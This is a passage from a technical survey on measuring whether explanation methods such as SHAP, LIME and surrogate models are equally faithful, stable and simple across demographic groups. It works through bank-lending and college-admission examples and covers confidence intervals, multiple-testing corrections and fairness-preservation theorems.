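This can create a gap between groups. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's exact SHAP value is its weight times the person's distance from the average. If debt has the largest weight but a woman's debt is exactly average, SHAP correctly gives debt a score of zero, and the overlap measure counts that as a mistake. If women's debts are closer to the average than men's, SHAP will seem less faithful for women. Dai and colleagues found only two significant gaps with this measure, for SHAP and Integrated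 Gradients, which both depend on a person's distance from a baseline. Plain gradients, which follow the weights, showed no gap.

For more complicated models, Dai and colleagues use the prediction gap. They add random noise to every feature outside the explanation's top $k$ and record how far the predicted probability moves:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|h(x) - h(\tilde{x})\bigr|, \qquad \tilde{x}_i = x_i + z_i \ \text{ for features outside the top } k$$

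Here $h$ is the predicted probability and $z_i$ is the noise. A small prediction gap is good because it means the features left out of the explanation hardly affect the prediction. Dai and colleagues set $k$ to 5 and averaged over 1,000 noisy copies of each person.

The prediction gap depends on the model's confidence as well as on the explanation. A logistic model adds up its features on the log-odds scale and then converts the total to a probability. Noise that raises the log-odds by 0.2 moves a probability of 0.50 to about 0.55, but moves 0.95 only to about 0.96. If the model's predictions are less confident for women, their prediction gap will be larger even when the explanations are equally good.

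Audits of language models usually delete words instead of adding noise. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability when the explanation's top words are removed from the text, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words are kept:

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R)$$

where $R$ is the set of top words. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. Dhaini and colleagues vary the number of words in $R$ and average the results. They describe $f$ as the probability of the correct class, whereas other papers use the class that the model predicted. With the correct class, a group for which the model makes more mistakes can get worse scores for that reason alone.

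Even perfect explanations can get different scores. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) compare two linear models. One spreads its weight fairly evenly across its features (0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4), while the other depends mostly on a single feature (0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2). With perfect explanations, the first gets 0.75 for comprehensiveness and 0.50 for sufficiency (where lower is better), and the second gets 0.90 and 0.35. They also found that the possible range of scores varies between inputs to the same model. So if a model relies on one word in texts about men and on several in texts about women, the men's explanations will get better scores, even if both sets are perfect.

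Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest scores that any ordering of the features could achieve for that input, and rescale:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible} - \text{lowest possible}}$$

Trying every ordering is practical only for very short texts, so they also offer a faster approximate search.

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) uses a correction that needs less computation, comparing the explanation with a blank input. Suppose a model gives its prediction a probability of 0.95 for men and 0.65 for women, and 0.50 when the text is blank. With only the top words, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.60. The men's probability falls by 0.15 and the women's by 0.05, so sufficiency looks three times better for women. But the top words keep two thirds of the difference from the blank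 input for both groups (0.30 of 0.45, and 0.10 of 0.15), so the normalised scores are equal.

This correction becomes unreliable when the model is barely more confident on an input than on a blank one, because the correction then divides by a very small number. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) traced one model's surprisingly high normalised scores to this problem. The model's predicted probabilities were often between 0.5 and 0.7.

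Deleting whole words can also produce text unlike the model's training data. Dhaini and colleagues therefore add "soft" versions of both measures, which randomly blank out part of each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) according to the word's importance score. Their formula for soft sufficiency is 1 minus the fall in probability, so higher values should be better, but elsewhere they list lower values as better. Anyone who reuses the measure should first check whether higher or lower values are better, because a mistake could lead them to identify the wrong group as worse served.

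### Choosing between measures that disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a measure called infidelity can each rank the same two explanations in the opposite order from the others. Infidelity compares the change in output that an explanation's scores predict with the change that actually happens:

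$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where $\phi$ contains the scores, $I$ is a random change to the input and $s$ is the model's output. Lower is better. This is close to what LIME minimises when it fits its regression, so with similar random changes it will tend to favour LIME.

Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone who owes more than 10,000 or has been in their job for less than two years. A woman meets both conditions for refusal, but her explanation names only her debt. The debt alone is enough for a refusal, so the explanation scores well on sufficiency. But the bank would still refuse her without the debt, so the explanation scores zero on comprehensiveness. If more women than men meet both conditions, explanations that name a single reason will show a gap between the two groups in comprehensiveness but not in sufficiency.

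Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice between comprehensiveness and sufficiency should depend on what the explanation claims, which depends on its form, its purpose and the rules that apply to it. The woman wants to know what to change, and paying off her debt would not get her the loan, so comprehensiveness suits her better. A reviewer who only wants to confirm that the bank had a valid ground for refusal might prefer sufficiency.

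Their main case is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. The official guidance requires the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but doesn't prescribe a single method for choosing them. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed comparing the refused applicant with an approved reference applicant and naming the factors that account for most of the difference. A test of such notices should probably use the same kind of comparison, since an applicant learns little from how the model would treat someone almost identical to her.

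Other recent work gives more reasons not to rely on one measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier finding that popular faithfulness measures correlate only weakly with one another, and recommends using several and reporting where they disagree. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong method, outscored leading methods on existing measures for image explanations.

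Measures that alter the input can create impossible cases. For example, noise could turn a 19-year-old's one year of credit history into a negative number. The same noise would rarely do this to a 50-year-old, so a gap in scores between young and old applicants could come partly from the model's behaviour on impossible cases. Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, a measure that avoids invented cases. It checks how well the features an explanation ranks highest predict the model's output across real people in the dataset. But a feature can predict the output without influencing it. If postcode closely tracks income, an explanation that cites postcode could score well even though the model uses only income.

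Researchers can test a measure by giving it pairs of explanations, one known to be more faithful than the other. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) builds on diagnosticity, the share of pairs in which the measure gives the more faithful explanation the better score. It is difficult to know which explanation is more faithful, so *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) uses artificial data. It also warns against confusing the features that actually determine the outcome with those the model uses, since only the latter matter for faithfulness.

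Diagnosticity is an average over all cases, so a measure could pass this test and still work badly for one group. A simple check is to score random explanations for each group as well. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) uses random attributions as a baseline, though not group by group. Suppose the prediction gap is 0.06 for women and 0.04 for men, but random explanations get 0.09 and 0.06. For both groups, the gap is a third smaller with the real explanations than with random ones, so the difference between 0.06 and 0.04 probably reflects the model's behaviour rather than the quality of the explanations.

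Differences in the data may have a similar effect. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and a method that removes one feature at a time on 32 datasets. Explanation quality seemed to depend mainly on how complex the dataset was and how its features were distributed, and not always on how well the model predicted. They compared datasets rather than groups of people, but groups within a dataset also differ in how their features are distributed.

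### Measures of robustness and simplicity

Dai and colleagues measure instability by adding a little noise to all of a person's features, producing a new explanation, and adding up the absolute changes in the scores:

$$\text{Instability} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert \mathcal{E}(x) - \mathcal{E}(\tilde{x}) \bigr\rVert_1$$

where $\mathcal{E}(x)$ is the explanation for person $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ is the noisy copy. An explanation that is always wrong in the same way is perfectly stable. The measure also grows with the size of the scores, so a group with larger scores will seem to have less stable explanations. Dhaini and colleagues, who look for the worst small change, avoid this by dividing the change by the size of the original explanation:

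$$\text{Sensitivity} = \max_{\lVert x - y\rVert \le r} \frac{\lVert \mathcal{E}(y) - \mathcal{E}(x)\rVert}{\lVert \mathcal{E}(x)\rVert}$$

where $r$ limits how far the altered input $y$ may be from $x$.

Inconsistency uses the same sum of absolute changes, but the input stays the same and only the random seed differs (the number that determines the program's random choices):

$$\text{Inconsistency} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \bigl\lVert \mathcal{E}_0(x) - \mathcal{E}_j(x)\bigr\rVert_1$$

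To measure inconsistency, Dai and colleagues compare the first explanation of an input with five others of the same input. A method that makes no random choices scores zero, the best possible score, even if its explanations are unfaithful. LIME's explanations would change somewhat even if no noise were added to the input, which inflates its instability score, so it is worth measuring both inconsistency and instability.

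The simplest measure of simplicity counts the features that matter:

$$\text{Feature count} = \sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[\,w_i > t\,]$$

where $t$ is a small threshold, 0.01 for Dai and colleagues. As printed, this formula leaves out features with negative scores. If the scores show support for approval, refused applicants will tend to have more negative ones, so their explanations will seem simpler, and a group with more refusals will seem to get simpler explanations. Dhaini and colleagues use absolute values, and report the share of words above a threshold of 0.1 instead of the number.

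The Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, measures how unevenly an explanation divides its scores among the features. With the absolute scores sorted from smallest to largest as $s_1, \dots, s_n$, it is

$$\text{Gini} = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{s_k}{\lVert s\rVert_1}\cdot\frac{n - k + 0.5}{n}$$

The Gini index is zero when all features have equal scores and rises as a few features dominate. Its maximum depends on the number of features. An explanation that gives one word the entire score has a Gini index of 0.75 in a four-word sentence and 0.95 in a twenty-word one. If texts about women are longer than texts about men, the index can differ between the groups because of length alone. None of the simplicity measures is a test of whether an explanation is true, so they are meaningful only alongside a measure of faithfulness.

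Human ratings cannot replace these measures. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) measures demographic gaps in plausibility, which is how well explanations match the reasons people gave, but a model's decisions may depend on quite different factors. Popoola and Sheppard cite research in which students judged simplified decision trees to be fairer than explanations of complex models, although the decisions were equally biased.

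### From scores to a gap

Once every person has a score, the auditor averages the scores within each group and compares the averages. Balagopalan and colleagues define two ways to do this. The maximum fidelity gap from average is the distance between overall fidelity and the fidelity of the worst-served group. The mean fidelity gap amongst subgroups, or mean pairwise gap, averages the absolute differences over all pairs of groups:

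$$\Delta = \max_j\,(\bar{F} - F_j), \qquad \Delta^{\text{group}} = \frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{j<k} |F_j - F_k|$$

where $F_j$ is the fidelity for group $j$, $\bar{F}$ is the fidelity over all people and $G$ is the number of groups.

With only two groups, the gap from average is always the smaller of the two. Let $p$ be the worse-served group's share of all people. Overall fidelity is $pF_{\text{worse}} + (1-p)F_{\text{better}}$, so

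$$\bar{F} - F_{\text{worse}} = (1-p)\,(F_{\text{better}} - F_{\text{worse}})$$

The gap from average shrinks as the worse-served group gets larger, because the average moves closer to that group's own fidelity. It therefore understates harm to a majority. With many groups, the mean pairwise gap can hide one that fares much worse than the rest. The table compares both measures with the difference between the best- and worst-served groups.

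| Case | Gap from average | Mean pairwise gap | Best minus worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 men at 93%, 200 women at 84% | 7.2 | 9 | 9 |
| 800 men at 84%, 200 women at 93% | 1.8 | 9 | 9 |
| Four groups of 200 at 93%, one group of 200 at 84% | 7.2 | 3.6 | 9 |

The most informative choice here is to report the difference between the best and worst groups, along with each group's fidelity and size. The formula with $(1-p)$ does not hold for AUROC, because overall AUROC also compares women with men and so is not an average of the groups' figures. A surrogate could rank people perfectly within each group but score all women too low, which would make the overall AUROC worse than either group's.

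Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *GESD*, offer a ready-made measure of the gap in stability. The name stands for Group-level Explanation Stability Disparity, and the calculation has five steps:

1. Compute SHAP and LIME explanations for a person and average the two.
2. Alter the person's data by adding random noise to some features and replacing others with a baseline value such as the dataset's average.
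3. Explain each altered copy in the same way and add up the absolute changes in the scores. Call the expected total $\Delta(x)$.
4. Convert each total into a stability score of the form $S = 1/(1+\Delta)$, which is 1 when nothing changes, and average the scores for each person.
5. Average the stability scores within each group. For two groups, GESD is the absolute difference between the averages. For more than two, it is their variance.

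The last step puts results for two groups on a different scale from results for three or more. Two groups with stability scores of 0.80 and 0.70 have a GESD of 0.10. If a third group also scores 0.80, GESD falls to about 0.002, although the lowest-scoring group is still 0.10 behind. An auditor with more than two groups should report the group averages instead.

The difference in stability between groups also depends on the units of the explanation scores. If $\Delta$ is 1 for men and 2 for women, the stability scores are 0.50 and 0.33, a difference of 0.17. Expressing the explanation scores in units ten times larger would divide both values of $\Delta$ by ten and reduce the difference to 0.08. Replacing features with the dataset's average is also likely to alter a minority's data more than a majority's, because the average lies closer to the majority. GESD also measures the stability of a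 blend of SHAP and LIME that an applicant would not normally receive. GESD could be useful for comparing models on one dataset with two groups, but a low value doesn't show that the explanations are faithful for anyone.

### Allowing for chance and setting a threshold

Suppose a bank tests a surrogate on 800 men and 200 women, and it agrees with the black box about 744 of the men and 168 of the women. Fidelity is 93% for men, 84% for women and 91.2% overall. The gap is 9 points, and the gap from average is 7.2. The 95% confidence interval for the gap, in percentage points, is

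$$9 \pm 1.96 \times 100\sqrt{\frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{800} + \frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{200}} \;\approx\; 9 \pm 5.4$$

or from about 3.6 to 14.4. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap, but its true size remains quite uncertain.

If the bank allows a gap of at most 5 points, it can't tell from this test whether it meets its own limit. The whole interval for the gap would have to lie below 5 to show that it does, or above 5 to show a breach. The bank should decide in advance which of these it must show. It also can't tell whether fidelity for women meets a minimum of 85%, because the interval runs from about 79% to 89%.

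Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of women. With about 880 women instead of 200, the margin of error on the gap would shrink from 5.4 points to about 3. Extra cases are fairly easy to get for measuring fidelity, because the bank doesn't need to know who repaid and can use refused applicants as well as approved ones.

Measures such as instability have no equally simple formula. The usual solution is the bootstrap, in which a program repeatedly draws a new sample of people from each group, with replacement, and recalculates the gap. The middle 95% of these gaps form the interval.

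A measured absolute gap is almost never exactly zero, even when the groups are equal. If true fidelity were 91.2% for both men and women, the measured gap would still average about 1.8 points across repeated tests of 800 men and 200 women. Without an interval, a small positive mean pairwise gap or GESD is therefore not evidence of unequal treatment.

Some audits use Cohen's $d$ to judge whether a gap is large:

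$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_M - \bar{x}_F}{\sqrt{(\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_F^2)/2}}$$

Cohen's $d$ is the difference between the men's and women's average scores, divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. Dhaini and colleagues treat a gap as considerable if $|d|$ is at least 0.2. In the bank's test, $d$ is about 0.28, which researchers conventionally call small, although the surrogate is wrong for 16% of women and only 7% of men. Cohen's $d$ helps compare measures with different units, but a threshold for concern should depend on how much a wrong explanation could harm the person who receives it.

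### Common statistical mistakes

Audits often compare many combinations of measures, methods, models and datasets. At a significance level of 0.05, about one test in twenty will find a gap when none exists. Dai and colleagues ran 162 tests, so they could expect about 8 significant results by chance if there were no real gaps. They reported about 30, which suggests that some of the gaps are real but doesn't show which ones.

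A common remedy is the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) applies. The correction sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $i$-th with $0.05 \times i/m$. The largest p-value within its limit counts as significant, and so do all smaller ones.

None of the 162 results would survive this correction. Dai and colleagues split each dataset at random five times, and their p-values come from comparing five averages for one group with five for the other. This comparison normally can't produce a p-value below about 0.008, even if all five averages for men exceed all five for women. For any result to survive the correction, at least 26 would have to reach that level, and only 16 in their table do. Five trials can establish little, so this does not mean that the gaps are absent.

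The five trials are also not independent, because each puts 80% of the people into the training set, so any two training sets share most of their members. Repeating the split shows whether a gap depends on one particular division of the data, but it can't show whether the gap would appear among new applicants. It is better to compute the confidence interval by resampling people and to report the variation between seeds separately. The report should also give the direction of the gap in every run, because a gap that favours men in three runs and women in two is easy to mistake for a consistent finding when only significant results are counted.

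The statistical test should also fit the design of the data. Dhaini and colleagues used some datasets made up of sentence pairs that differ only in gendered words, such as "he" and "she". The natural analysis is to take the difference in scores within each pair. But they used the Mann-Whitney test, which treats the two lists of scores as unrelated and so loses much of the benefit of pairing.

Very large samples have the opposite problem: even trivial gaps become statistically significant. If fidelity is 93% for 80,000 men and 92.5% for 20,000 women, the p-value is about 0.02, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap is only 0.1 to 0.9 points. A bank with a limit of 5 points could ignore a gap that small.

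Combining attributes quickly produces very small groups. If only 30 of the 200 women are Black and fidelity for them is 84%, the margin of error is about 13 points either way. When an auditor picks out the worst of many small groups, its low score may also be due to chance. If ten groups of 30 people each have a true fidelity of 90%, the lowest measured fidelity will typically be around 82%. An auditor who finds such a group should test it again on new cases before concluding that its explanations are worse. If there are too few new cases, the report should give the interval and say that the question is unresolved, since leaving the group out would make it look as if nobody had found a problem.

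## How equality across groups bears on faithfulness, robustness and simplicity

Faithfulness, robustness and simplicity are goals for the explanations themselves, while equality across groups concerns how these qualities vary from one group of people to another. A loan applicant may discover that her explanation is wrong or cluttered, but she cannot tell from it whether women generally get worse explanations than men. A method can give all groups equally bad explanations, and one that explains well on average can still give one group much worse explanations.

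### Faithfulness and the average

A surrogate that agrees with the black box about everybody has no fidelity gap. One that agrees about nearly everybody can have a large gap, because its mistakes may all concern the same group. If overall fidelity is $F$ and a group makes up a share $p$ of all people, the group's own fidelity is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-F}{p}$$

or zero if this is negative. Suppose a surrogate has 95% fidelity over 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 belong to a minority. It is wrong about 50 people. If all 50 are in the minority, fidelity is 50% for the minority and 100% for everyone else. With a minority of only 50, the surrogate could be wrong about every member.

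For the other 900 applicants, the same average means that fidelity is at least 94.4%. The average therefore indicates how faithful the explanations are for the majority much more reliably than for the minority. To be sure of 90% fidelity for the minority of 100 without testing it separately, a bank would need overall fidelity of 99%.

An explanation method can easily achieve equality across groups while being unfaithful and useless. A surrogate that flips a coin matches the black box for about half of the men and half of the women, so it has no fidelity gap apart from chance. The same holds for any other grouping, including ones nobody thought to check. A feature attribution method that gives everybody the same scores, say 1 for debt and 0 for everything else, is also equally stable and equally sparse in all groups.

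When the surrogate is too simple, high average fidelity can still come with unequal fidelity across groups. Dai and colleagues (2021) describe a black box that approves people in one group when a feature exceeds 5 and people in the other group when it exceeds 6. The group with the cut-off of 6 makes up 27% of the population. LIME's boundary for everyone was much closer to the majority's cut-off. Suppose the feature's values are spread evenly from 0 to 10 in both groups, and the surrogate can use only one cut-off.

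| Surrogate's cut-off | Fidelity, majority (73%) | Fidelity, minority (27%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100% | 90% | 97.3% |
| 5.5 | 95% | 95% | 95.0% |
| 6 | 90% | 100% | 92.7% |

Software that maximises average fidelity will select a cut-off of 5. Equal fidelity requires 5.5, which lowers the average by 2.3 points and raises the minority's fidelity by 5 points. If the groups were the same size, all three cut-offs would average 95%, so fidelity could be equalised without lowering the average. The trade-off comes from the limit on the surrogate, since one that could use group membership would apply both cut-offs and match the model for everybody.

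### Whether a surrogate shows the black box's unfairness

People sometimes use a surrogate to judge whether the black box treats groups fairly. For this they need fairness preservation, which Dai and colleagues define with a tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$\bigl|\,\mathcal{M}(f) - \mathcal{M}(E_f)\,\bigr| \le \epsilon$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is a measure of group fairness, $f$ the black box and $E_f$ its surrogate. The idea is that explanations of a fair model should not raise a false alarm, and explanations of an unfair model should not make it look harmless.

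Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the surrogate's demographic parity gap minus the black box's gap equals the difference between the two groups' mean signed errors. A person's signed error is the surrogate's output minus the black box's, where 1 means approval and 0 means refusal. It is +1 when the surrogate approves someone the black box refuses, and −1 when the surrogate refuses someone the black box approves.

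The proof takes three steps. Write the surrogate's output as $E(x) = B(x) + \varepsilon(x)$, where $\varepsilon(x)$ is the signed error. Averaging over each of the groups $a$ and $b$ gives

$$\bar{E}_a = \bar{B}_a + \bar{\varepsilon}_a, \qquad \bar{E}_b = \bar{B}_b + \bar{\varepsilon}_b$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$\mathrm{DP}_E - \mathrm{DP}_B = \bar{\varepsilon}_a - \bar{\varepsilon}_b$$

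The first step holds for any surrogate, however bad, because it only defines the error, though Balagopalan and colleagues present it as valid when the surrogate imitates the black box with high fidelity. They also checked the theorem on decision trees and found a correlation of exactly 1 between the two sides, which was guaranteed because the theorem is an identity.

LIME has no single surrogate for all cases, so each person's own local surrogate is evaluated on that person. Other standards of fairness lead to similar theorems. Equal opportunity, for example, compares approval rates only among people who would repay, so the averages cover only those people, and the auditor must know who they are.

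Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that fidelity gaps are critical to preserving fairness, but this is true only if fidelity means the mean signed error. They note that the theorem does not concern the size of errors regardless of direction. Most people think of fidelity as how often the explanation agrees with the model, and equal agreement across groups does not preserve fairness.

| | Men | Women | Gap |
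| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black box approves | 60 | 40 | 20 points |
| Surrogate wrongly refuses | 10 | 0 | |
| Surrogate wrongly approves | 0 | 10 | |
| Surrogate approves | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Fidelity | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Mean signed error | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.20 |

The surrogate has the same fidelity for men and women, yet it doesn't reproduce the black box's 20-point gap. The surrogate with a cut-off of 5.5 has the same problem. The black box approves 50% of the majority and 40% of the minority, whereas the surrogate approves 45% of each, with 95% fidelity for both. People can also deliberately build surrogates that make a biased model look fair.

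A surrogate can also have unequal fidelity across groups without changing the demographic parity gap. If it matches the black box for every man, but wrongly approves 10 of 100 women and wrongly refuses another 10, fidelity is 100% for men and 80% for women, but both groups' approval rates stay the same. The fidelity gap equals the change in the demographic parity gap only when all the errors go in one direction.

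High fidelity in both groups does offer some protection. A group's mean signed error can't be larger than its share of errors, so

$$\bigl|\mathrm{DP}_E - \mathrm{DP}_B\bigr| \le (1 - F_a) + (1 - F_b)$$

If the surrogate has 90% fidelity in each group, its gap can differ from the black box's by up to 20 points, as in the table. With 97.5% in each group, the difference is at most 5 points. A minimum of 85%, which might be good enough for other purposes, would allow a difference of 30 points. A small fidelity gap alone doesn't guarantee fairness preservation, which is another reason to set a minimum for every group.

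It also matters whether the outputs are probabilities or decisions. In one of Balagopalan and colleagues' tests, a neural network predicted whether people earned over $50,000. LIME's agreement with the network's decisions differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, while the mean signed errors in the predicted probabilities differed by only 0.8 points. By the theorem, the explanations almost exactly preserved the gap between the sexes' average probabilities, but they may have badly misrepresented the gap in decisions. If the black box gives every woman in a group a probability of 0.51 and the surrogate gives each of them 0.49, the mean signed error is tiny, but with a cut-off of 0.50 the black box predicts that all of them earn over $50,000 and the surrogate predicts that none do.

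Checking fairness preservation requires the black box's predictions and each person's group. Anyone who has these can calculate the black box's demographic parity gap directly, so they have little need for explanations that preserve fairness. Dai and colleagues have in mind people who see only the explanations. These people must rely on someone else to check fairness preservation, and a report of equal fidelity across groups can't replace that check.

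### Simplicity

Shorter explanations tend to have larger fidelity gaps, according to an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues. They varied the number of features that explanations could use for a neural network that predicted which intensive-care patients would die. The data covered about 21,000 patients, with 49 variables for each.

LIME and SHAP explanations with fewer features had larger gaps in AUROC between the sexes. SHAP has no gap when it uses all the features, because its scores then add up to the prediction, but a gap appeared when some features were left out. For global surrogates, the gap varied with the number of features without a clear direction, although decision trees with few features (15, for example) sometimes had larger gaps. The income data showed similar trends. When the researchers measured fidelity by accuracy instead of AUROC, explanations with fewer features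 often had larger gaps.

This pattern arises partly because leaving out features makes a surrogate wrong about more people, and only a surrogate that makes mistakes can distribute them unequally. The pattern can't continue down to zero features, though. A global surrogate with no features gives everybody the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 for every group and the gap is zero. Its accuracy gap equals the black box's demographic parity gap, because a surrogate that always refuses agrees with the black box in each group exactly as often as the black box refuses. So a bank can't assume that one more feature will narrow the gap, and has to measure it with the number of features it intends to use.

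*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) describes a related problem within a single person's explanation. Fidelity averages a local surrogate's errors over the neighbourhood of a case. But someone who reads an explanation citing "debt and income" will probably apply it to people with the same debt and income, and the surrogate may be unreliable for those people. Allowing more features may not fix this and can make it worse. So two groups with equal fidelity could still get explanations that are not equally reliable where people apply them.

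Requiring equally simple explanations for all groups is riskier than requiring equally faithful ones. Dai and colleagues (2022) do not consider unequal sparsity a problem in itself, since the model may actually use more features for one group. They warn that in that case, enforcing equal sparsity could substantially reduce fidelity.

Suppose a bank's model approves applicants over 30 if their debt is low and ignores everything else. It approves younger applicants if they meet at least two of three conditions: low debt, a good income and a permanent contract. Half of the applicants meet each condition, and the conditions are independent of each other. A correct explanation needs one feature for the older applicants and three for the younger ones.

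| Features allowed | Best fidelity, over 30 | Best fidelity, 30 and under |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 75% |
| 2 | 100% | 75% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

Allowing a second feature does not help the younger applicants. If an applicant has both low debt and a good income, or neither, the decision is settled, but otherwise it depends entirely on the contract. Allowing three features lets everyone have a correct explanation, but the older applicants' explanations still have only one feature with a non-zero score. To make the explanations equally long, the bank would have to either shorten the younger applicants' explanations, making some of them wrong, or add false reasons to the older applicants' explanations.

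The younger applicants do have to put in more effort, because their explanations are longer to read. The bank could make this easier by presenting the three conditions clearly, or it could ask whether the model needs all three.

A sparsity gap can appear even when the model is no more complicated for one group than for another. Dai and colleagues found about as many sparsity gaps for logistic regressions, which use the same weights for everybody, as for neural networks. Most of the gaps for logistic regressions came from SHAP and Integrated Gradients. These methods give more scores near zero to people close to the baseline, so those people's explanations count as simpler.

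### A theorem about simplicity and inequity

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that simple rules for selecting people can always be improved in both efficiency (the average qualification of those admitted) and equity (the share of those admitted who come from a disadvantaged group). The theorem is about selection rules, not explanations, so it does not prove that simple explanations are unfair to disadvantaged groups.

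In their model, an applicant's features fully determine how qualified they are, regardless of group. The better a combination of features, the higher the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged people who have it. A simple rule sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, as a short decision tree does, and assigns everyone in a cell the cell's average qualification. The theorem also assumes that no two averages coincide by accident and that at least one cell mixes people with different qualifications.

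In a numerical version of their example, a college has 500 advantaged and 500 disadvantaged applicants, and only those with both good grades and a strong essay are qualified. Among the advantaged, 90% have good grades and 80% have strong essays. Among the disadvantaged, 10% have good grades and 20% have strong essays. Grades and essays are independent within each group. For simplicity, the college ignores the essays. It then has 500 applicants with good grades, of whom 450 are advantaged (360 of them qualified) and 50 are disadvantaged (10 of them qualified).

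If the college admits 100 of these at random, it can expect 10 disadvantaged students and 74 qualified ones. If it instead admits the 10 qualified disadvantaged applicants first and then chooses 90 of the others at random, it can expect about 17 disadvantaged students and 76 qualified ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple rule can be improved in some such way. The improved rule is at least as good on both counts however many people the college admits, and strictly better on both for at least one number of admissions.

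The improved rule uses group membership and isn't simply the most accurate rule. A more accurate rule can be worse for the disadvantaged group than a simple one. If the college read every essay and admitted exactly the 370 qualified applicants, only 10 would be disadvantaged. If it admitted 370 applicants on grades alone, about 37 would be disadvantaged.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that simplification gives decision-makers a reason to discriminate. A college that reads applicants' essays as well as their grades learns nothing more from their group. If the college sees only grades, an applicant with good grades has an 80% chance of being qualified if advantaged and a 20% chance if disadvantaged, so a college that cares only about qualifications would prefer the advantaged applicant. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this with rules that stop employers asking about criminal records.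 A field experiment by Agan and Starr found that racial disparities in callbacks grew after such rules took effect.

Whether these results apply to a surrogate depends on how people use it. A bank might replace its black box with a decision tree that imitates it, and rank applicants by the tree's scores. If the score at the end of each branch is an average of the black box's scores, the tree is a simple rule in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's sense, with the black box's score in place of the true qualification. The theorem then applies if the black box does not use group membership and its scores meet the condition about disadvantage, which is demanding because it must hold for every pair of feature combinations.

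A surrogate that only explains decisions doesn't admit anybody, so it has no efficiency or equity to improve. LIME and generalised additive models are also mostly outside the definition, because they add up separate contributions instead of sorting people into cells. Equity in the theorem is also unrelated to fidelity. For example, suppose that a black box gives the college's qualified applicants a score of 1 and all others 0. A surrogate based on grades alone gives 0.74 to applicants with good grades and 0 to the rest, and a score of at least 0.50 means admission.

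| | Advantaged | Disadvantaged | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score, black box | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Average score, surrogate | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| Admitted by black box | 72% | 2% | 70 points |
| Admitted by surrogate | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Fidelity (same decision) | 82% | 92% | −10 points |

Fidelity is higher for the disadvantaged group, so the theorem does not show that simple surrogates serve such groups worse.

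It does help to predict how a simple surrogate will misrepresent the black box. Under the condition about disadvantage, the disadvantaged people in any mixed cell have a lower average score than the advantaged people in the same cell. A surrogate that ignores group membership gives them all the same score, so it scores the disadvantaged too high and the advantaged too low. Balagopalan and colleagues' theorem implies that it must understate the gap in average scores, as it does here (0.59 instead of 0.70). The surrogate can still exaggerate the gap in decisions, and in this example it does so by 10 points.

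### Robustness

Robustness can mean that a surrogate keeps working after the data distribution shifts, or that small changes in a person's data barely change the explanation. Equality across groups bears on each differently.

Equal fidelity protects a surrogate against a shift in the mix of groups. If fidelity is the same for men and women, a change in the proportion of women among the applicants can't alter overall fidelity.

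A surrogate that is equally faithful across groups may become unequal when the mix of applicants changes. Suppose it matches the black box for 95% of applicants with small debts and 75% of those with large debts. This year, 20% of men and 20% of women have large debts, so fidelity is 91% for both. Next year, the share rises to 40% among women and stays the same among men. Fidelity for women falls to 87%, although neither the surrogate nor the black box has changed. If women make up a fifth of the applicants, overall fidelity falls by only 0.8 points, so a bank that monitors only the average will probably miss the problem.

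Small changes in a person's data raise a different question, because the model may be responsible for unstable explanations. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, prove a link between the stability of explanations and the smoothness of the model. They define an explanation method's astuteness as the probability that two similar people get similar explanations:

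$$A_{r,\lambda} = P\bigl[\,d(\phi(x), \phi(x')) \le \lambda\, d(x, x') \;\big|\; d(x,x') \le r\,\bigr]$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the explanation for person $x$, $d$ is a distance, $r$ sets how close two people must be to count as similar, and $\lambda$ limits how fast explanations may change. The model is smooth with constant $L$ if its outputs for two similar people almost always differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them.

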